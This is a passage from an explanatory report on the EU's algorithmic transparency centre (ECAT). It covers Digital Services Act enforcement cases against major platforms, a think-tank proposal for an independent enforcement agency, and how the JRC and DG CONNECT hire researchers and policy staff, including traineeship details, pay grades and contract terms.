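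The decision on X concerned transparency, and much of it rested on things anyone could check, such as whether a user could buy a "verified" badge without proving their identity. The cases against the marketplaces Temu and AliExpress are closer to ECAT's subject. Temu based its assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from its own site, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. The Commission also had evidence from test purchases, in which a high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. According to *DSA tracker #10*, from the newsletter datalawgy, AliExpress used no quantitative metrics in its assessment and did not properly examine how its recommender and advertising systems help illegal products spread.

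Some cases end without a fine. TikTok settled the complaint about its advertising archive with binding commitments in December 2025. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes the commitments it accepted in November 2026 on how Meta's users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. On 3 December 2026, the Commission made a new preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk assessments. The evidence included complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators had passed on. Again, the Commission doesn't mention ECAT.

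### What ECAT can publish

Researchers can publish little of their case work. Article 84 binds Commission staff to professional secrecy about confidential information they obtain under the DSA, and Article 79 limits the use of information from requests, interviews and inspections to the purposes of the law. An analyst who finds something remarkable in TikTok's internal data therefore can't write it up as a conference paper. The Commission publishes its final decisions with business secrets removed, but a decision can take years and doesn't credit the person who ran the analysis.

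ECAT's public research relies on material other than platforms' confidential data. According to ECAT, its recent report *Banning Mobile Phones in Schools* compares how the media in different countries frame the debate over phone bans. The report can show which arguments dominate in which country, but not whether the bans work. Another JRC study looks at how adolescents and young people across the EU use AI chatbots for emotional support and advice, and how much they trust them. Researchers from the unit have also won an award at the leading conference on recommender systems, so at least the unit as a whole can do enforcement work and still earn academic recognition.

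ECAT has good reason to build ties with outside researchers, because they can publish what its own investigators often can't. It scheduled its third annual research workshop for 25 November 2026 in Seville, with generative AI as the main theme. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *ECAT Research Workshop 2026* (2026) invited work on questions such as whether generative AI makes platforms more addictive and how it affects recommendations and existing safety controls. ECAT planned for about 90 participants and at most 15 accepted submissions. It gave priority to work that uses the DSA's transparency tools, such as the advertising archives and researchers' right to request data under Article 40.

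The theme relates directly to enforcement. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of Grok, an AI tool that had produced manipulated sexual images. The case partly concerns whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform, as the DSA requires for changes with a critical impact on risk.

### Slow cases and political pressure

The cases take a long time. The Commission took almost two years to fine X for the transparency breaches. Its investigation of X's recommender system, which it extended to cover Grok, began in December 2023. The rabbit-hole finding against TikTok came 32 months after proceedings opened. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) points out that the finding closely echoes research Amnesty International had been publishing since 2023.

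Some of this delay comes from following a fair procedure. The Commission has to let the company see the evidence and respond to it, and then be ready to defend its decision in court, whereas a campaign group can publish a finding as soon as it is convinced. But a recommender system can change many times in 32 months, so the investigators' findings may describe a version that is no longer in use. The Commission could use interim measures more often, although it would be acting on weaker evidence.

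Political pressure is the more serious worry. The United States has demanded concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs, and a committee of the US House of Representatives has attacked the DSA as censorship. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that the Commission could be too lenient with American companies to avoid retaliation, or too harsh with foreign ones to please protectionists at home. It proposes that an independent agency enforce the DSA instead.

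Bruegel supports this with a simple game-theory example. Say the EU gains 3 from enforcing its rules and loses 5 in a trade war. If the US is certain to retaliate, enforcement leaves the EU with 3 − 5 = −2 and giving in leaves it with 0, so it gives in. Now suppose an independent agency enforces the law and no politician can stop it. The US can no longer gain anything from a tariff. If it loses 2 from enforcement and 4 from a trade war, it ends up with −2 without the tariff and −6 with it, so it should drop the threat.

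The game is inconsistent about how the US behaves. In the first half the US retaliates even when doing so hurts itself, but in the second it weighs its interests and stops. A government that wants a reputation for carrying out threats might punish the EU anyway. Bruegel's own example is mixed. In January 2026 the US threatened Britain over an investigation of X, even though the British government doesn't control the regulator, Ofcom. Ofcom's independence did not prevent that threat, though it may have made giving in impossible.

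Bruegel also concedes that there is as yet no evidence that the Commission has enforced the law incorrectly, partly because a case that was never opened leaves no evidence. Since March 2026, the Commission has fined Temu and AliExpress and issued several preliminary findings against Meta, so it hasn't stopped enforcing the law. But Temu and AliExpress are both Chinese-owned marketplaces, and each was fined more than the only American company among the three fined so far. US pressure could explain this, but it could also be that unsafe chargers are easier to prove than harm from an algorithm, and three fines are too few to tell which explanation is right.

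The Commission says publicly that it simply applies the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said when presenting the February 2026 finding on TikTok's addictive design that Europe enforces its legislation to protect its children and citizens online. Her statement came a month before Bruegel's proposal and doesn't address who should enforce the law. There is a reasonable case for keeping enforcement inside the Commission, and Bruegel accepts one part of it, that officials who enforce a law learn where it fails and can use that knowledge when they draft the next one. Bruegel thinks this matters less for the DSA because it doesn't expect the law's obligations to change soon.

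The proposal would move ECAT out of the JRC. Bruegel would build the agency from ECAT and DG CONNECT's DSA staff, much as the EU once staffed its chemicals agency with JRC experts. It estimates that the agency would need 200 to 250 people to supervise the 21 services Bruegel counts. The estimate is based on a comparison with the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, which expects to have slightly more than 400 staff for 40 financial groups. The EU would first have to amend the DSA, and setting up the agency would then probably take three to four years.

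## How are people hired, and how do research posts differ from policy posts?

As long as ECAT belongs to the JRC, it hires in the same ways as the JRC's other teams. Recent graduates can join as trainees for five months. Most researchers join as contract agents, who are fixed-term employees of the Commission. The AI research posts are usually in function group IV (FG IV), the highest of four groups. Doctoral students, senior scientists and civil servants on loan have separate routes. DG CONNECT hires many of its own DSA specialists on the same kind of contract as the JRC, so the jobs differ mainly in the work involved.

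### The scientific traineeship

The JRC wanted about 50 trainees across 11 fields for October 2026, according to its *Call for expression of interest*. One field was AI, machine learning and complex systems, with projects on what the latest models and agents can do, where they fail and how they affect society. The JRC didn't say how many places each field would get, but an even split would give AI four or five. Applicants interested in how platforms influence people's choices could also look at behavioural science, and for the security field, the JRC wanted people who could apply AI.

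The traineeship lasts five months, and the JRC doesn't extend it. Trainees work full-time and mostly on site. They receive between €1,338 and €1,741 a month, depending on the cost of living where they work. The starting point is a quarter of the basic salary of an official in the entry grade for graduates, AD 5. That salary is €6,152.64 in Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025), a pay table from the EU body that manages Europe's contribution to the ITER fusion reactor. So before the adjustment a trainee gets

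0.25 × €6,152.64 = €1,538

The Commission does not deduct tax or social contributions, and trainees have to declare the money themselves. Trainees who stay at least three months may also get a lump sum for travel, for example €275 from Prague to Ispra.

Applicants must be nationals of an EU country or of a country associated with the EU's research programmes. They need at least a three-year degree, and they must either have received their latest degree in the past five years or be enrolled in a master's or doctoral programme. All applicants need English at level C1, which is close to fluent. EU nationals also need a second EU language at B2, enough to take part in most discussions.

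Assessors score the applications without knowing who wrote them. They look at education, languages, relevant experience, IT skills, time abroad, publications and motivation. The JRC may then apply guiding rates for each nationality to keep a geographical balance, so the highest-scoring applicants don't necessarily all make the shortlist. Units may contact shortlisted candidates for an informal interview, and some of these candidates will not get an offer.

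Anyone who has spent more than six weeks in an EU institution, body or agency is ineligible for a JRC traineeship, whether they were a trainee, an employee, an outside contractor, a seconded expert or a visiting scientist. Two months as an assistant to a member of the European Parliament, for example, would be too long. The JRC wants to give as many newcomers as possible a chance, according to its traineeship rules (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The Commission's general Blue Book traineeship, which also has JRC places in Brussels and Seville, is likewise for people without such experience, so a graduate can do one or the other, but not both.

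A traineeship gives access to the Junior Professionals Programme, a Commission scheme for people early in their careers, but no right to a later job or priority for one. Trainees must still meet the programme's own eligibility requirements and "further boundary conditions", which the JRC's call doesn't list. Postponing the start date can affect eligibility for other openings at the Commission, so it is worth checking these conditions first.

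The JRC takes trainee applications in spring for an October start and in autumn for a March start, and each call is open for only about four weeks. The call for March 2026 ran from 23 September to 21 October 2025 (EU Careers, *Scientific Trainee positions*, 2025), and the one for October 2026 closed on 12 May (EU Bubble Jobs, *Joint Research Centre is hiring a Graduate Trainee*). If the call for March 2027 followed the same calendar, it closed in October 2026, and the next chance is the spring call for October 2027. Careers slides by the Joint Research Centre (2025) advise applying in November for a March start, which would have been too late in 2025.

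### Applying for a research contract

A contract agent goes through four steps:

1. Register in one of two databases. The general one for FG IV, called CAST Permanent, serves many EU institutions and agencies. The other is the JRC's own call for researchers, which has been open since 2015.
2. Apply for a particular vacancy on the JRC's recruitment portal.
3. Pass a computer-based test. People who have already passed the general one and are on a valid reserve list can go straight to the vacancy.
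4. Attend an interview.

The two databases have different tests. The test for the researchers' call covers knowledge of the candidate's chosen field. The Joint Research Centre's *Computer-Based Competency Test for Selection Procedure* gives a pass mark of 15 out of 30. Candidates take the test in their second language, which must be English, French or German, so a native English speaker presumably has to use French or German. Only those who pass go on to the interview, according to Prometric's *JRC* page for candidates.

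The choice of database matters most for people without a doctorate. The Joint Research Centre's *Call for expressions of interest* for researchers requires either a doctorate or a degree plus five years of professional experience. But the AI vacancies of March 2026 required either a doctorate or a degree plus three years of experience. Someone with a master's degree and three years in a laboratory was therefore qualified for the job but not for the JRC's own database, and had to use the general one. The researchers' call also does not list law among its fields.

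The researchers' call accepts citizens of associated countries such as Norway, but the *Project Officer* page of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) describes its vacancies as open to citizens of EU member states. A Norwegian researcher could therefore get into the database and still be ineligible for a job at ECAT, so they may want to ask the JRC before preparing for the test.

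### Two AI vacancies from March 2026

The code of a JRC vacancy shows where the job is. In 2026-JRC.T.3-SVQ-FGIV-002704, the parts are:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Year |
| JRC.T.3 | The algorithmic transparency unit |
| SVQ | Seville, from its airport code |
| FGIV | Contract agent, function group IV |
| 002704 | Serial number |

This was the researcher post in trustworthy AI, and applications closed on 17 April. In the same month ECAT advertised for an applied data scientist to work on DSA enforcement. The formal requirements look almost identical, but the two advertisements were for rather different people:

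| | Researcher in trustworthy AI | Applied data scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Research to support AI policy | Technical evidence for DSA enforcement |
| Without a doctorate | Degree and 3 years of AI research | Degree and 3 years of experience in a relevant discipline |
| Other essential experience | Research on evaluating AI, plus practical evaluation of models | Data science, data engineering, or building and evaluating AI systems |
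| English | C1 | C1 |

The biggest difference between the posts is research experience. For the researcher post, the Joint Research Centre wanted a record of research on subjects such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. An engineer who has spent three years building a shop's recommender system and has published nothing fits the data scientist post well. For that post, the Centre listed strong software engineering and experience of inspecting e-commerce platforms as advantages.

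Other JRC teams can set stricter entry requirements for AI researchers. NLP People's *Project Officer Researcher in Artificial Intelligence and Media Monitoring* reproduces a JRC vacancy that required a doctorate, peer-reviewed publications and at least two years of experience after the degree.

### Pay and length of contract

FG IV researchers get a contract of 36 months, which the JRC can renew up to a maximum of six years. The Joint Research Centre's *Vacancy Notice* (2026) for another post in Seville gives the basic salary as €4,449.31 to €6,444.59 a month, and the advertisement for the data scientist gives the same range. New recruits cannot expect to negotiate within it, because experience determines the grade. The following table combines the grading rules in the Joint Research Centre's *Contract Agents 3b Employment Conditions and Net Salary Simulations* (2023) with the July 2025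 pay rates from Fusion for Energy, which match the JRC's range to the cent:

| Qualification and professional experience | Grade | Basic monthly salary |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | 13 | €4,449.31 |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034.18 |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €6,444.59 |

A researcher with 16 years of experience thus starts on the same salary as one with six.

Take-home pay depends on the person's family and origins as well. People who move to the country for the job usually get an expatriation allowance of 16%. They must never have been nationals of that country, and they must not have lived or worked there for the five years ending six months before they started. For a single person at grade 13 without children, that comes to

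0.16 × €4,449.31 = €712 a month

A Spanish researcher in Seville doesn't get this allowance, but a German colleague there may. The Commission then deducts pension and other social contributions, which came to 12.71% of basic salary in the 2023 document, and an EU income tax with rates from 8% to 45%. It also adjusts pay for local living costs. In 2022, this set pay at 92% of the Brussels level in Ispra, 97.4% in Seville and 109.8% in Petten.

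In the JRC's simulations from that time, a single person at grade 14 took home €3,537 a month, or €4,239 with the expatriation allowance, before the adjustment for location. Salaries have gone up since then, so someone starting now would probably take home more.

### Doctoral, senior, seconded and longer-term posts

Doctoral students join the JRC through the Collaborative Doctoral Partnerships, in which the JRC and a university design and supervise a project together. ERA Portal Austria's *JRC opens call for Collaborative Doctoral Partnerships 2026* (2026) explains that only universities and research organisations can apply to become partners. Once a partnership exists, students can apply for its projects through the JRC's calls for doctoral candidates. The JRC employs them for the 12 to 24 months they spend at one of its sites, and they spend the rest of the time at their home institution.

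These students have "grantholder" contracts under the employment law of the host country. To be eligible under the JRC's grantholder rules, they must be nationals of an EU or associated country, or have lived in an EU country for at least five years before the contract starts. An Indian student who has lived in Germany for six years could therefore qualify, but would be ineligible for the JRC's call for contract researchers because of their nationality.

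The JRC's jobs page lists only two types of grantholder, doctoral students and senior scientists. Senior scientists need either a doctorate and ten years of research experience, or 15 years of research experience after their degree. The page lists no separate fellowship for people who have just finished a doctorate. In practice, the FG IV contract serves as the postdoctoral post. An older version of the JRC's *Call for expressions of interest* begins "Europe needs post-doc researchers".

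Civil servants from a national, regional or local administration, or from an international organisation, can work at the JRC as seconded national experts for up to four years. They apply through their country's permanent representation to the EU, or the equivalent office for other countries and organisations, rather than directly to the JRC. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *Vacancies for Seconded National Experts* page lists one vacancy in research and five in inspections, all in Seville or Ispra. An official from a national regulator who has worked with recommender systems would have more openings in inspections, where either two years of relevant research experience or a doctorate is enough.

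Temporary agents fill established posts for a limited time and are paid considerably more than contract agents. The European Commission's *Project Officer* (2026) notice advertised one such research post in Ispra, at grades AD 5 to AD 7, with applications due in July 2026. The basic salary at AD 5 is 38% higher than a contract agent's at grade 13, and almost as high as that of a contract agent with 17 years of experience. To become a permanent official, a researcher has to pass an open competition run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO).

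### Research posts and policy posts

For policy posts, the clearest evidence is a large DG CONNECT recruitment call, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the Digital Services Act Enforcement Team* (2025). DG CONNECT expected to hire about 60 people, 50 of them in FG IV. The FG IV places were for lawyers, policy specialists, operations specialists, technology specialists and people who measure website traffic, with a maximum of ten for each group. The call didn't cover the AI Office, which is also part of DG CONNECT and may hire on different terms.

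| | JRC researcher in trustworthy AI | DG CONNECT policy specialist | DG CONNECT legal officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Evaluating AI systems, research for policy | Checking platforms' compliance, drafting requests for information, contributing to guidelines | Drafting decisions and other legal documents, contributing to court cases |
| Minimum background | Doctorate, or degree and 3 years of AI research | Relevant degree and 2 years of experience | Relevant degree and 2 years of experience |
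| Place | Seville | Brussels | Brussels |
| First contract | 3 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Maximum | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

A policy post can still involve technical subjects. DG CONNECT wanted policy specialists who understood recommender systems and the risks of generative AI, and it accepted engineers as well as lawyers and political scientists. Researchers and policy specialists differ in what they produce. If both work on how a video app affects teenagers, the researcher designs a user study, runs it and writes up the result. The policy specialist decides what to ask the company, compares its answer with the law and helps to write the decision.

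The specialists in traffic measurement hold technical jobs outside the JRC. They estimate how many people use each platform, and the Commission uses those estimates to check which services have passed 45 million users and to work out how large a supervisory fee each should pay. An error in an estimate could affect whether a company falls under the strictest rules.

DG CONNECT also recruited data scientists, software engineers and forensic investigators to work alongside ECAT, which the call describes as "fully embedded and integrated in the DSA enforcement team". Most of these specialists were to work in Brussels, but they could also ask for Seville or Ispra. Two data scientists could therefore sit in the same office and investigate the same platform, one on a three-year contract with the JRC and the other on a one-year contract with DG CONNECT. For this kind of work, the team is a better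 guide to the job than the employer, and an ECAT data scientist may have more in common with a colleague in DG CONNECT than with a HUMAINT researcher in the same JRC unit.

Researchers have more freedom to publish than policy staff. The notice for the other Seville post lists publishing in peer-reviewed journals as a task, and HUMAINT has a long record of academic papers. DG CONNECT didn't list academic publishing among the tasks of its policy or legal specialists. Confidentiality limits what anyone working on a case can publish, including ECAT's own staff. A JRC report usually carries a disclaimer that it may not reflect the Commission's position, whereas a legal officer who drafts a decision is writing the Commission's position.

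That brings policy and legal staff closer to the decisions, although their superiors and the commissioners still make the final ones. A JRC researcher can influence the same decision through evidence or advice, but may never find out how much difference it made, as with the experts who advised on general-purpose models. ECAT's data scientists are in between, because a case can depend on their evidence even though they don't decide how to use it.

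A researcher hired for Seville has to live near Seville, even though the job is done largely on a computer. Under the 2023 conditions, staff had a right to telework one day a week, and up to three days if their manager agreed, but they could normally work from outside their place of employment for only ten days a year.

The JRC's three-year contract gives more security at the start than DG CONNECT's one-year contract. Both are the same type of contract, though, and a person can spend at most six years on it across the whole Commission. After four years at ECAT, a data scientist could spend at most two more at DG CONNECT before having to find a different kind of post, pass a competition or leave the Commission.
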